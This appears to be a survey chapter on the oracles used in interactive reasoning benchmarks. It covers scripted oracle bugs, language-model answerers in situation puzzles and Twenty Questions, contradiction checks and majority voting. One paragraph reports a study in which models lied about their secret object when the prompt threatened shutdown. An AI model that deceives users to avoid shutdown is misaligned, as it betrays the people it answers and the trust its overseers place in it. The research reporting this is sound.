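Some questions have no exact answer until someone defines a word. When a Captain asked "Is red close to green?", the human Spotter said no, while the expert annotators all said yes. The printed program counts two ships as close only if they touch along the side of a square. This rule is clear, but the agent doesn't know it and might have meant "close" to include ships two or three squares apart.

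Hidden conventions cause similar trouble. The coding Spotter is instructed to answer "no" to "Are there any ships in Row A?" if the Captain has already uncovered every ship square in that row. This is usually what a player wants to know. But the Captain's instructions don't include this convention, so an agent that takes the "no" literally might conclude that it has misunderstood the board.

Even the oracle for Guessing Numbers can have an ordinary bug. Suppose the hidden number is 5281 and the agent breaks the rules by guessing 1111. A function that checks each guessed digit separately would report one digit in the right place and three in the wrong place, even though the hidden number contains only one 1. An agent may well try such a guess to find out whether a digit occurs in the number.

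Bugs become more likely when language models write the oracle. For the Oracle benchmark, one model writes the code for each black box, a second plays against it, and a third reads the record and repairs the code until it considers the program correct. A mistake can remain in the benchmark if the test game doesn't trigger it or the third model doesn't notice it. Fan and colleagues found that models often made errors when writing whole games from scratch, so they supplied tested code for the shared parts, such as reading queries and counting turns, and let the models write only the rules of each game.

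### Checking the code

Programmers can test scripted oracles like any other software, often completely. Guessing Numbers has 5,040 possible hidden numbers and as many legal guesses, and a computer can go through all of the roughly 25 million pairs in minutes. For each pair, the test can check that the two counts add up to no more than four, that swapping the guess and the hidden number leaves them unchanged, and that the function never reports three digits in the right place and one in the wrong place, which is impossible. A complete test must also include illegal queries, because legal guesses all have four different digits and so would not reveal the bug with 1111.

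Enumeration can also find mistakes in the description of a task. In building MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues used a fast procedure to propose minimal sufficient sets and found that it could be wrong when the rules exclude some combinations of values. They give an example with two variables and a target, for which the rules allow only three cases:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
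| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target always equals $x_1$, so one query is enough. But the fast procedure could list both variables as necessary, and an agent that correctly named only $x_1$ would then lose credit. The team therefore added a second program that tries every combination of the proposed variables, discards the impossible ones and rejects any set with an unnecessary variable.

Battleship has roughly a billion possible boards, too many to run every program on all of them. Programmers can instead use unit tests, which are small cases whose correct answers they already know. A test for the "Row e" question needs a board on which row E contains a hidden ship and column 5 does not, because on many other boards the wrong program returns the right answer by luck. Other useful cases are the corner squares, ships the Captain has already sunk, and fields missing from the table.

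Another check is to ask a question and its negation. "Is there a hidden ship in row E?" and "Is row E free of hidden ships?" must get opposite answers, or "unknown" both times. This test also exposes some missing entries. If the program answers "no" both when asked whether Elena is left-handed and when asked whether she is right-handed, it has probably treated a missing value as false. The test can't detect a consistent misreading, however. If the translator reads row E as column 5 both times, the answers will still be opposite, but both may be wrong.

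To catch such errors, a benchmark could have two models translate each question independently and run both programs on a few thousand random boards. If the programs ever disagree, at least one model has mistranslated the question, or the question is ambiguous. Comparing the programs only on the true board would miss most of these cases. Vague rules are harder to find automatically. Fan and colleagues still removed about 70 games by hand after their automated tests and filters, because the games were ambiguous, badly calibrated or otherwise unsuitable.

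### What the agent can no longer ask

To get exact answers, a benchmark has to restrict what the agent may ask. Some restriction is useful anyway. Grand and colleagues allow only yes-or-no replies because a Captain could otherwise ask for the coordinates of all the ships. A fixed list of queries is much more restrictive. Of the 931 questions that people asked in Battleship, 41% depended on earlier moves or messages, or were vague or ambiguous. Players could have rephrased many of them, but a benchmark with fixed queries doesn't test whether an agent can ask them clearly.

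Fixed formats also introduce a new way to fail. In Fan and colleagues' games, a malformed query ends the episode. Gemini-3.1-pro, the most successful model, ran out of turns only once but made 316 format errors. If these counts cover all 2,370 game instances, format errors caused about half of its failures, regardless of what it had worked out about the hidden state.

Designers of these benchmarks argue that removing the story doesn't change the reasoning. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, the 2026 version of the Oracle paper, compares the agent to a chemist who runs experiments on an unknown reaction. Fan and colleagues tested part of this claim by rewriting their games as stories. For example, the points of an abstract graph became patients in a contact network. Success rates usually fell, but never by more than about 8 percentage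 points, and sometimes they rose. The skill seems to survive a change of wording. But the agent still had a fixed set of queries in the story versions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have thought of those questions itself.

In another experiment, the same team gave models the answers to all legal queries at once. GPT-5.4 improved from 49.2% to 54.8%, while Gemini-3.1-pro fell from 74.2% to 70.8%. Both should have improved a great deal if choosing good questions were the main difficulty. A long list of answers may itself be confusing, but the result suggests that these games mostly test how well a model combines evidence. MT-InfoSeek also uses an exact oracle, but its logic problems put more weight on asking, because models succeed once they have the right values.

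AR-Bench allows a direct comparison between a scripted task and free questions, though only with older models. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limit from 25 to 100 rounds, Llama-3.1-70B's success rate in Guessing Numbers rose from 8% to 18%, but its final scores on situation puzzles hardly improved. Models typically misread feedback or failed to test where a digit belonged in the number game, while in the puzzles they invented details, which GPT-4o did in 72% of its failures. An agent in Guessing Numbers can in principle list all 5,040 possible solutions and cross them off. In the puzzle about the dead man's letter, it has to think of the possibility that the death was staged before it can ask about it.

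## Language models as oracles: how they are set up and how single answers go wrong

An agent can ask whether a death was staged only if the oracle can answer questions that nobody listed in advance. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the agent works out what a hidden object can be used for by asking about its material, shape, size and surface. They considered a lookup table as the oracle, but it could have answered only a fixed set of questions, so they used a language model with a description of the object. With a language model, however, nobody can verify that an answer is correct by reading the code.

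### Two requests for every question

In TurtleSoup-Bench, the program sends the oracle model two requests for each question. In one of the benchmark's puzzles, a man comes home to find a woman with a handgun who says she is going to kill him. The hidden truth is that the man is a drama critic who once wrote that an actor was unconvincing as a murderer, and the woman is that actor in disguise, trying to prove him wrong. Suppose the agent asks whether the person with the gun really wants to kill the man.

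1. The program fills a template with the short story, the hidden truth, the answering rules and the question.
2. The model returns one word, which here should be "no". The template forbids explanations, reasoning and hints.
3. The program sends a second request with the same two texts, the question and the puzzle's key clues. There are five here, and one is that the threat served another purpose. The model replies only whether the question bears on a key clue.
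4. If it does, the program adds the key-clue mark to the answer and passes both to the agent.

The request about key clues doesn't include the answer the model has just given, and neither request includes earlier questions and answers. The model therefore judges each question as if it were the first, and nothing in the set-up stops it from contradicting itself between turns.

### What "deterministic and truthful" covers

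Zhou and colleagues treat the oracle as part of the game, like the rules or the board. They write it as a function,

$$(a_t, f_t) = f_{\text{respond}}(q_t, S_{\text{bot}}, K_{\text{lib}}),$$

where $q_t$ is the question at turn $t$, $S_{\text{bot}}$ the hidden truth, $K_{\text{lib}}$ the list of key clues, $a_t$ the answer and $f_t$ the key-clue mark. A function always gives the same output for the same input, which is what "deterministic" means. "Truthful" means that the output agrees with the hidden truth.

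The first property comes mostly from the settings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The benchmark sets it to 0, so the model always picks the most probable word. Zhou and colleagues also fix the random seed. These settings make replies largely repeatable, although rounding can still cause slight variation when a model runs on a provider's servers. The team also used the name "gpt-4o" without a date, which can refer to different versions of the model over time.

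No setting guarantees correct answers. The template tells the model to judge strictly by the text, but the model may misunderstand the text, the question or the rules, and at temperature 0 it will tend to repeat the same mistake. A more consistent model can also be less accurate. When Huang and colleagues drew three replies to each Twenty Questions query at temperature 0.6, Qwen3-30B gave the same reply all three times for over 95% of queries, compared with about 92% for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini agreed more often with a human annotator.

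Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the low scores to the oracle's difficulty in understanding questions and answering them faithfully, and write that a flawed oracle "systematically derails the reasoning process". Oracle quality also varies within the benchmark because each model answers its own questions. Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the six agents, may therefore also have had the weakest oracle, though the worst model at solving isn't always the worst at answering.

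### How a single answer goes wrong

In one TurtleSoup-Bench puzzle, the narrator has repaid kindness with enmity by breaking a promise to bring help for coworkers trapped in the desert. His boss obstructed the rescue, and the coworkers died. The agent asked whether the failure to keep the promise had directly caused actual harm to the benefactors, and the oracle answered "no". To answer correctly, it had to recognize that the benefactors were the coworkers and connect the missing rescue with their deaths. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model failed to make this connection. The "no" is defensible if "directly" is read strictly, since the boss also played a part. But an agent that receives only "no" can't tell that the answer depended on that word, and will probably conclude that the benefactors came to no harm.

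In another puzzle, the oracle gave a false "unknown". A grandmother promises the narrator all her property, but her will leaves the narrator nothing. The real inheritance is a valuable stamp on the will's envelope, a gift that only the narrator, a stamp enthusiast, would understand. The agent asked whether the grandmother had intended the narrator to discover the property without help, and the oracle answered "unknown". A person would say "yes", because there is no other good reason to hide a gift where only one heir would recognise it. But this is an inference about her intentions, and the rules require the model to answer "unknown" rather than speculate. A cautious model can easily apply that rule to things the story clearly implies.

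The opposite error is to read too much into the text. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, did this with a TurtleBench story in which a child, "urged by my mother", absent-mindedly enters a lift to go to school. A player guessed that the child didn't like going to school. The story doesn't say whether this is true, and the human label is "incorrect", which in TurtleBench includes "unknown". The model ruled the guess correct and explained that a child who enters the lift absent-mindedly after being urged is less inclined to go. Yu and colleagues say it fixated on a small detail. The child was still sleepy, which explains the absent-mindedness without any dislike of school.

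Oracles can also go wrong when they rely on outside knowledge. TurtleSoup-Bench forbids it, but in Twenty Questions the oracle may know only the hidden object's name and has to supply all other facts itself. Huang and colleagues asked three models whether a Christmas tree is a living thing. Qwen3-30B answered "no", while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and a human annotator all passed on the question. The answer depends on whether one imagines a growing fir, a felled one or a plastic one. Asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, Qwen3-30B answered "yes" and the others again passed, since people carved the faces but not the mountain. In both cases, Qwen3-30B answered for one version of the object, and the agent could not tell which.

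A description of the object helps only with the properties it includes. Jiang and colleagues' oracle, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human labels on 98.0% of questions about material but only 84.8% of those about size. Many of its errors came from comparisons the description doesn't settle, such as whether the object is larger than a shoebox. This oracle is allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", so it has to guess in borderline cases. An oracle following TurtleSoup-Bench's rules would answer "unknown" to the same question, and would be wrong whenever the answer is obvious to anyone who has seen the object.

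Answers also depend on wording, even when the content of the guesses is the same. Yu and colleagues translated their guesses and stories from Chinese into English and checked the translations by hand. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 79.6%, while Llama-3.1-405B's rose from 81.8% to 87.0%. Adding two worked examples to the English instructions raised DeepSeek-V2.5's accuracy from 68.4% to 76.4%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well be less sensitive to wording.

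Negation is a particular risk, partly because instructions about it can be confusing. In TurtleBench's instructions, the guess "He didn't drink turtle soup" is treated as a question about whether the man drank it. The model should reply "correct" if the guess is correct "or the answer is affirmative". If the man did drink the soup, the instructions support both "incorrect", because the guess is false, and "correct", because the answer to the underlying question is yes.

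### Why a good solver may be a poor oracle

To solve a situation puzzle, an agent has to invent explanations and test them, whereas an oracle already has the explanation and has to decide what follows from it. Guessing from small clues can therefore help an agent but make an oracle's answers worse. An agent could reasonably take "absent-mindedly" as a clue that the child dislikes school, because it can ask and drop the idea if the answer is no. An oracle that makes the same inference presents it to the agent as a fact.

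Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two models as both agents and oracles in their SPLAT study. The models were about equally good as agents, with Llama-3-70B solving 34.5% of the puzzles and WizardLM-2 solving 35.5%. As oracles for the hard puzzles, WizardLM-2 agreed with people on 90.2% of answers and Llama-3-70B on only 71.4%. On easy puzzles, Llama-3-70B was the better solver (64.1% against 58.5%) but still the worse oracle (80.2% agreement against 84.2%). Chen and colleagues describe the oracle's task as "relatively simple and objective", which fits WizardLM-2's results much better than Llama-3-70B's. The comparison covers only 20 puzzles per difficulty level and two old models, but it still shows that a high score as an agent doesn't qualify a model as an oracle.

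### Forbidding explanations leaves less room to reason

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can build on the ones before. If it may write only "yes", "no" or "unknown", it has to reach the answer without first writing down that the coworkers were the benefactors, that no rescue came and that they died. Jiang and colleagues' oracle has the same restriction, with a limit of 20 tokens on each reply.

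An explanation from the oracle could give away the solution, so the agent should not see it. But the program could let the oracle write out its reasoning, pass only the final word to the agent and keep the rest for researchers who want to know why an answer was wrong. Reasoning models already work in roughly this way. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in TurtleSoup-Bench, reasons before its final reply even when the instructions demand a single word, so the one-word limit affects it less than it affects GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B.

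It is harder to establish whether this makes the answers better. In TurtleBench, o1-preview scored 84.4% and the smaller o1-mini 73.7%, both below GPT-4o, which did not reason first. Yu and colleagues then took 65 guesses that the seven other models had judged correctly and gave them to o1-preview again, this time asking for its reasons, and it got 29 right. They also found that its outputs tended to be longer when it was wrong, and suggested that extra reasoning may introduce noise.

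Neither finding isolates the effect of reasoning. The team ran o1-preview at temperature 1.0, the only setting available, so some answers would have changed even with the original instructions. Asking a model again only where it failed is likely to produce some successes by chance. The model had also produced hidden reasoning the first time, so the new instructions added only a visible explanation. The longer outputs may just mean that difficult guesses take longer and go wrong more often.

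The Battleship study by Grand and colleagues is more encouraging, but it doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of code. A cleaner test would ask one model the same situation-puzzle questions with and without private reasoning, several times each, and count false unknowns and over-reading separately. Reasoning might well reduce false unknowns by helping the model find implications, but also give it more opportunities to find implications that aren't there.

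A model can also give probabilities instead of a one-word answer. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge in Twenty Questions to assign probabilities to "yes", "no" and "maybe" that add up to 1. "Maybe" is for questions that are ambiguous, underspecified or open to interpretation. Such an oracle could give the Christmas tree 0.5 for "maybe" and divide the rest between "yes" and "no", whereas a one-word "no" looks the same whether the model is doubtful or certain. The probabilities are still the model's own estimates, however, and it may be confident in a wrong answer.

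### Larger and newer models

More capable models do answer better in the two most direct comparisons. Each used 300 questions with human labels:

| Oracle model | Task | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Object properties, Jiang and colleagues | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Object properties, Jiang and colleagues | 93.4% |
| GPT-5 | Object properties, Jiang and colleagues | 95.5% |
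| Qwen3-30B | Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues | 92.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues | 96.0% |

Replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-14B removed more than half of the disagreements, but later gains were small. GPT-5 agreed with people on only about six more questions than Qwen3-14B, and GPT-5.4 on four more than GPT-5-mini. In the test by Huang and colleagues, most of the remaining disagreements with the annotator were about the boundary between categories, as were most of those between models. A stronger model can't remove these, because the rules don't determine the answer, but it should make fewer plain mistakes, such as denying that the benefactors came to harm.

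Size alone is a poor guide when the models come from different developers. On TurtleBench's Chinese guesses, Qwen-2-72B scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than five times as many parameters. The order was reversed in English. Newer models also aren't always more consistent. In Huang and colleagues' medical tasks, GPT-5-mini gave the same reply to identical inputs about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for the newer GPT-5.4. Most of the changes were to or from "not sure", so GPT-5.4 may simply have been less consistent about when to give that answer.

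### How the key-clue mark can repair or reinforce an error

The mark gives the agent a second piece of information about each question, which can limit the damage from a wrong answer. If the oracle had marked its "unknown" about the grandmother's intention, the agent would at least have learned that her intention mattered and could have rephrased the question. In the printed case, the oracle told the agent that the question had no useful answer and, without a mark, gave no sign that the agent was close to the solution.

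The "no" about the benefactors carried the mark, which made the error worse. The agent in TurtleSoup-Bench keeps marked answers in a separate record of the most important facts, which it consults whenever it summarises the case. The false statement that the benefactors came to no harm would go into this record, where the agent is less likely to question it than it would be in an ordinary reply.

In principle, the mark could also have warned the agent of a wrong reply. In the template for the key-clue request, the model is asked whether the question touches on a key clue, but also whether it agrees with the truth and significantly advances the reasoning. These criteria conflict when a guess is false but important. In the handgun puzzle, the question whether the person really wants to kill the critic meets the first criterion because it touches on a key clue, but fails the second because the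 guess is false. If the model marked only true guesses, a marked "no" would be a contradiction, and the agent could infer that one of the two replies was wrong.

In practice, the model doesn't apply the criterion of truth consistently. In the episode about the ignored apology from Zhou and colleagues, the oracle marks two "no" answers. One answers whether the narrator's lover is still alive and is a good clue, so an agent can't treat a marked "no" as a sign of error. The oracle also uses the mark less selectively than its name suggests. It marks 15 of the 30 replies in that episode, although a puzzle has fewer than six key clues on average.

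The same episode contains the marked "unknown" that contradicts the benchmark's definition. An "unknown" can be marked because the model decides on the mark without seeing the answer and the program doesn't compare the two. The agent kept asking what had caused the narrator's regret, and three questions later it got a marked "yes". The mark may have helped by keeping the agent on the topic, although it might have continued anyway.

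A program could easily detect an "unknown" that comes with a mark, and could then send the question to the same model again or to a different one. This would catch some false unknowns, because the hidden truth is relatively likely to settle a question that bears on a key clue. It would miss cases like the grandmother's, where both requests fail. Such cases are probably common, because the same model reads the same texts for both requests and may misunderstand them in the same way.

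### Oracles that answer in free text

Some oracles have no answer categories. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent ask open questions, such as what material the hidden object is made of. In most of its games, the oracle is Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 0.6. It receives the name of one of 858 everyday objects and instructions to reply "Correct" when the agent names the object, so its answers about the object come from its own knowledge. The instructions contain no rule about truthfulness or about how to handle questions the model can't answer.

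Hutson and colleagues report two kinds of oracle error. The first is a wrong reply, usually because the model has misunderstood the question or misjudged how it applies to the object. They see no simple solution to these errors, which come from the model's incomplete knowledge of objects. The second is a reply that is technically correct but misleading. If the agent asks whether it can hold the object in its hands, and a person can just barely do so, "yes" is true, but the agent will probably assume the object is much smaller than it is. A free-text oracle could add "but only just", though nothing requires it to.

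Free text can also give away too much. When Hutson and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B ask open questions except when guessing the object, its success rate as an agent rose from 39.4% to 97.4%. Open questions are more informative, but how much each reply reveals depends on the oracle. In one example, the agent asks what the object is made of, and the oracle replies that it is shiny and metallic, although the agent hadn't asked about its appearance. A third model blocks questions such as "What is the object?", but it checks only the agent's questions. The team found this checker 95% accurate on 1,000 hand-labelled questions but report no comparable test of the oracle. That test would be harder because a sentence can be partly true, or true but misleading, and so doesn't fit into a single cell of a confusion matrix.

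## Inconsistent answers within one episode

Finding the errors described so far requires comparing a reply with the hidden truth. Replies can also contradict each other, and the conversation alone is enough to show it. If an oracle tells the agent that the man in the letter puzzle had help disappearing and later says that he acted alone, at least one reply is wrong.

A set of replies is inconsistent if no single hidden truth could make all of them correct. An oracle can be wrong without being inconsistent. Suppose it misreads the letter puzzle and takes the writer of the letter to be the dead man's twin. It could answer 30 questions about the twin without contradicting itself. A contradiction therefore shows that there is an error somewhere, but a consistent set of replies may be entirely wrong. (The exception is a hidden truth that contradicts itself, like Elena's entry in *Guess Who?*,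 where even a faithful oracle will give conflicting answers.)

In the notation used earlier, let $S$ contain the opening story and one statement for every definite reply. After a "yes", this is the statement inside the question, and after a "no", it is the negation of that statement. The replies are consistent if

$$S \not\models \bot \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \not\models u, \quad S \not\models \neg u$$

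for every statement $u$ to which the oracle replied "unknown". The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction. In words, all the definite replies can be true together, and they don't already settle a question that the oracle left open. If both conditions hold, the statements in $S$ could themselves serve as the hidden truth, and every reply would be correct.

### The log of "The Last Rose"

"The Last Rose" is the TurtleSoup-Bench puzzle about the ignored apology, and Zhou and colleagues print all 30 of its questions and replies. By turn 8, the agent knew that the narrator and a lover had quarrelled, that the lover had sent flowers with a card, and that the lover had left after the narrator ignored it. The next replies, with the questions shortened, were these:

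| Turn | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Did news of the lover's accident trigger the regret? | Yes |
| 10 | Did the accident directly cause the lover's death? | No |
| 11 | Is the lover still alive? | No |
| 12 | Did the accident indirectly cause the death? | No |
| 13 | Was it suicide? | No |
| 14 | Did an illness cause the death? | Yes |
| 15 | Did the diagnosis come before the flowers? | Yes |
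| 16 | Was the accident directly related to the illness (e.g. a worsening or death)? | Yes |
| 17 | Did the accident hasten the death by worsening the illness? | Unknown |
| 18 | Did the accident happen after the lover left? | Yes |
| 19 | Was the accident a sudden health crisis that led to hospital? | No |

The replies in turns 10, 12, 14 and 16 are an odd combination, but they don't contradict each other. According to them, the lover died of an illness, and the accident was directly related to that illness but did not cause the death, even indirectly. These replies could all be true if the illness made the lover unsteady, and the lover fell on the stairs as a result, was unhurt, and died of the illness some days later. Every other reply in the table except the one in turn 17 also fits this story.

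Turns 12 and 17 are harder to reconcile. If the accident hastened the death by worsening the illness, it was an indirect cause. The "no" in turn 12 rules that out, so the reply in turn 17 should also have been "no", not "unknown". Under the oracle's prompt, "unknown" means that the hidden truth leaves the matter open, which contradicts turn 12. The two answers are consistent if "unknown" means "unimportant", as the paper's definition allows, or if the oracle chose it because the accident never worsened the illness and the question made no sense.

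The log doesn't include the hidden truth, so a reader can't tell which reply is wrong. If the hidden truth doesn't mention any effect of the accident, "unknown" was correct in turn 17 and should also have been the reply in turn 12. If it rules out any effect, the reply in turn 12 is correct and the one in turn 17 is a false unknown. If the accident hastened the death, both replies are wrong.

In its summary after turn 25, the agent resolved the tension by treating "accident" as another word for the death. Turns 10 and 12 are then trivially correct, since a death doesn't cause itself, and turn 16 fits as well. But in the same summary the agent also took the lover's leaving to mean the death, so turn 18 would place the death after itself.

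### Where contradictions come from

The oracle in TurtleSoup-Bench doesn't receive earlier questions, so it had to interpret "the accident" in turn 12 without the context of turn 9. It may have interpreted the phrase as a mishap in turn 12 and as the death itself in turn 16, where the agent's question gave "death" as an example. Each reply would then be reasonable on its own, but they would be about different events.

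Small changes in wording add to the inconsistency. Within eight turns, the agent asked whether the accident directly caused the death, indirectly caused it, was directly related to the illness, and accelerated the death. An oracle that judges each question separately may distinguish "related" from "caused" differently each time.

Random sampling probably had little effect on the answers in this log, because the oracle ran at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, a model can give opposite answers to the same question. In the TurtleBench retest, 29 of o1-preview's 65 judgements changed from wrong to right. Yu and colleagues infer from this that the model probably doesn't compare several lines of reasoning before it answers, but the new instructions may also have contributed to the changes.

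Variation between runs can do harm even when the oracle's answers are consistent within each episode. If an oracle takes "accident" to mean a mishap throughout one agent's episode and the death throughout another's, neither agent receives contradictory answers, but they are solving different puzzles. Zhou and colleagues ran each puzzle only once, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

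### Oracles that choose their own secret

An oracle with a written hidden truth can at least consult the same text for every answer. In some games, though, the model has to choose the secret itself, as a person does in Twenty Questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) pointed out that a chatbot doesn't choose an object and stick to it. When the player asks for the solution, the model makes up an object that fits its earlier replies. If that response is regenerated from the same point, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

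A standard language model's state depends only on the text it has processed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Every run contains the same text up to that point, so the model is in the same state each time. If it later reveals a 7 in one run and a 3 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE". A reasoning model could write down a number in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning between turns.

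*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can't guarantee answers consistent with a secret if its replies depend only on the conversation. Suppose two secrets, $s$ and $s'$, both fit the conversation $H$ but require different answers to the player's next question, $x$. The model draws its reply from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$, which is the same whether the secret is $s$ or $s'$, so the model can't guarantee the correct answer in both cases.

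The proof covers only secrets that vary from game to game. It doesn't apply to a model that always chooses the word "jazz", because the model's parameters fix that choice. It also doesn't imply that a model without a secret must contradict itself, since such a model can check each reply against the conversation so far and make sure that at least one possible secret always fits its answers.

The Twenty Questions task in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model can keep its answers consistent. The model under test is the oracle, and a program asks the questions. The model gets a list of 80 to 100 nouns with their attributes, secretly chooses one and answers up to 20 yes/no questions according to the list. The program tracks which words still fit all the replies, and the model loses as soon as none do. About one in five questions about attributes is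 a trap, because earlier replies already determine the answer. For instance, after the model has denied that its word is an animal, the program may ask whether it is a mammal.

Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of games, the cheaper Flash in 91.2% and Flash-Lite in 82.5%. All three models date from early 2025. High scores don't show that the models had a secret in mind, since they could work out every consistent answer from the word list and the conversation. The games also tend to be short, averaging about six turns for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

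Longer games cause more trouble. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told GPT-4o to think of an object and then asked up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. With $X$ as the set of 60 possible objects, they count a contradiction as soon as

$$\{x \in X : x \text{ fits every reply so far}\} = \varnothing.$$

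GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of 200 games, after about 75 questions on average. It still did so in 79% of games when told at every step which object it had, and in 72.5% when also given the correct rankings of the objects by weight, size and so on. Reminding a model of its object therefore helps only a little if it misjudges individual comparisons. Contradictions of this kind should now be rarer in practice, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and most benchmarks stop after 20 or 30 questions.

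### Testing for a hidden choice

Consistent replies don't reveal whether a model has made a choice, so researchers have looked for more direct tests. Huang, Sun and colleagues told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate copies of the conversation, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If there is a hidden choice, the probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1:

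$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1.$$

For most of the 17 models, the sum was close to 0. These models denied every number, perhaps because any single guess is likely to be wrong. A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model chose a number, since one version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, copied the conversation after every turn and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen. In a number game, GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, although a second language model found no contradictions in its replies in the original conversation. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's secret choice. Shkolnikov argues that the model had never made a choice, and tested this with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. When he wrote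 into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8, for example, the models gave the stated choice about 99.9% probability and the drift almost disappeared. This supports his explanation, since the same models could retain a choice once the text contained one.

Private notes can also keep a model's answers consistent. Baldelli and colleagues had models host Hangman or play a patient with a hidden diagnosis. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked one copy to reveal the secret and asked the others about five candidates that all fitted the earlier replies. Four models without notes confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the other candidates in 2–26% of episodes. When a program made the models update private notes every turn, the largest model reached 100% in Hangman. The notes didn't help everywhere, and Qwen3-32B still reached only 16–20% in the diagnosis game.

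An oracle can contradict its secret even when the secret is written down, if the prompt gives it a reason to hide it. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) had models state their chosen object in every reply, then asked about each candidate in a separate copy of the conversation. Under neutral rules, none of the three models denied every candidate. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if the user identified the object, Gemini-2.5-Flash denied every candidate in 27% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%. An oracle's instructions should therefore not give it anything to win or lose.

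The simplest solution for a benchmark is to have a program choose the secret object and include it in the oracle's prompt on every turn. This also makes grading fairer, because if the oracle chooses its object only at the end, an agent may lose for naming another one that fits every reply equally well.

### Checking an episode for contradictions

The following replies are invented for the letter puzzle. In the hidden truth, trusted contacts arranged the man's transport.

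| Turn | Question | Reply | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Did anyone help him disappear? | Yes | Somebody helped him |
| 7 | Did a relative help him? | No | No relative helped him |
| 11 | Did anyone outside his family help him? | No | Nobody outside his family helped him |
| 14 | Did he act entirely alone? | Unknown | The hidden truth leaves open whether he had help |

The check has four steps.

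1. Turn each question and reply into a full statement. Replace words such as "he" or "the accident" with what they refer to, and note where the reference is unclear.
2. Compare the statements in pairs. Turns 3 and 14 clash, because if somebody helped him, he did not act alone and the last reply should have been "no".
3. Test the whole set. Turns 3, 7 and 11 pass every comparison in pairs, but they can't all be true, since a helper must be either a relative or not.
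4. Flag the episode, record the smallest group of replies that clash, and consult the hidden truth to find out which is wrong. Here, it is the "no" in turn 11, along with the "unknown" in turn 14.

An episode of 30 questions has 435 pairs of replies, few enough for a program to send each pair to a language model. Checking all the replies together is simple if there is a list of possible secrets, as in Multi-Turn Puzzles, because the program only has to cross off the secrets that no longer fit. Situation puzzles have no such list, so a person or a language model has to judge. To avoid false alarms, the checker should try to write a short story in which every reply is true. The story about the fall on the stairs makes the replies at turns 10, 12, 14 and 16 of "The Last Rose" all true, though a hasty checker might have flagged them.

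The number of flagged episodes also depends on the agent, because an agent that asks overlapping questions gives the oracle more chances to contradict itself. To compare oracles fairly, evaluators can copy the conversation at the end of the episode and ask each oracle the same extra questions, including negations of earlier ones. The agent never sees these replies, so they can't affect its solution.

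### Past replies and majority votes

An obvious remedy is to give the oracle the earlier questions and replies. In "The Last Rose", they would have made clear which accident the agent meant, and the oracle could have relied on turn 12, which already settled the question in turn 17. This doesn't prevent every contradiction, since GPT-4o had the whole conversation in its context in the comparison game and still contradicted itself.

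The drawback is that an early mistake can spread. Suppose the agent asks whether the man faked his death, and the oracle wrongly answers "no". If the agent later asks whether he staged the accident, an oracle that is shown its earlier reply may answer "no" again to stay consistent, although the hidden truth clearly supports "yes". The agent then gets two wrong answers instead of a contradiction that might have revealed the error, and checking the log for contradictions doesn't reveal it either. A benchmark could show the oracle the earlier questions without the replies. The oracle could then tell what "the accident" refers to without being influenced by its earlier mistakes.

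Majority voting takes the most common of several replies to the same question. If each reply is wrong with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 0.1$, this is 2.8% instead of 10%. But a model that misreads a question will often misread it every time, and at temperature 0 the three replies will nearly always be identical. In the retest, o1-preview got 36 of the 65 guesses wrong again, and more votes might not have corrected many of these. Voting also lowers accuracy on a question that a model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 45% of the time, the majority of three is right 42.5% of the time. Votes from different models may be more independent, but all of the models can still get an ambiguous question wrong.

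Voting can also create contradictions. Suppose the oracle reads the letter puzzle three times and each reading is consistent:

| | Did anyone help? | Did a relative help? | Did an outsider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading 3 | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | No | No |

The majority replies are the same contradictory set as in turns 3, 7 and 11 because the program takes a separate vote on each question, so the winning replies can come from different readings.

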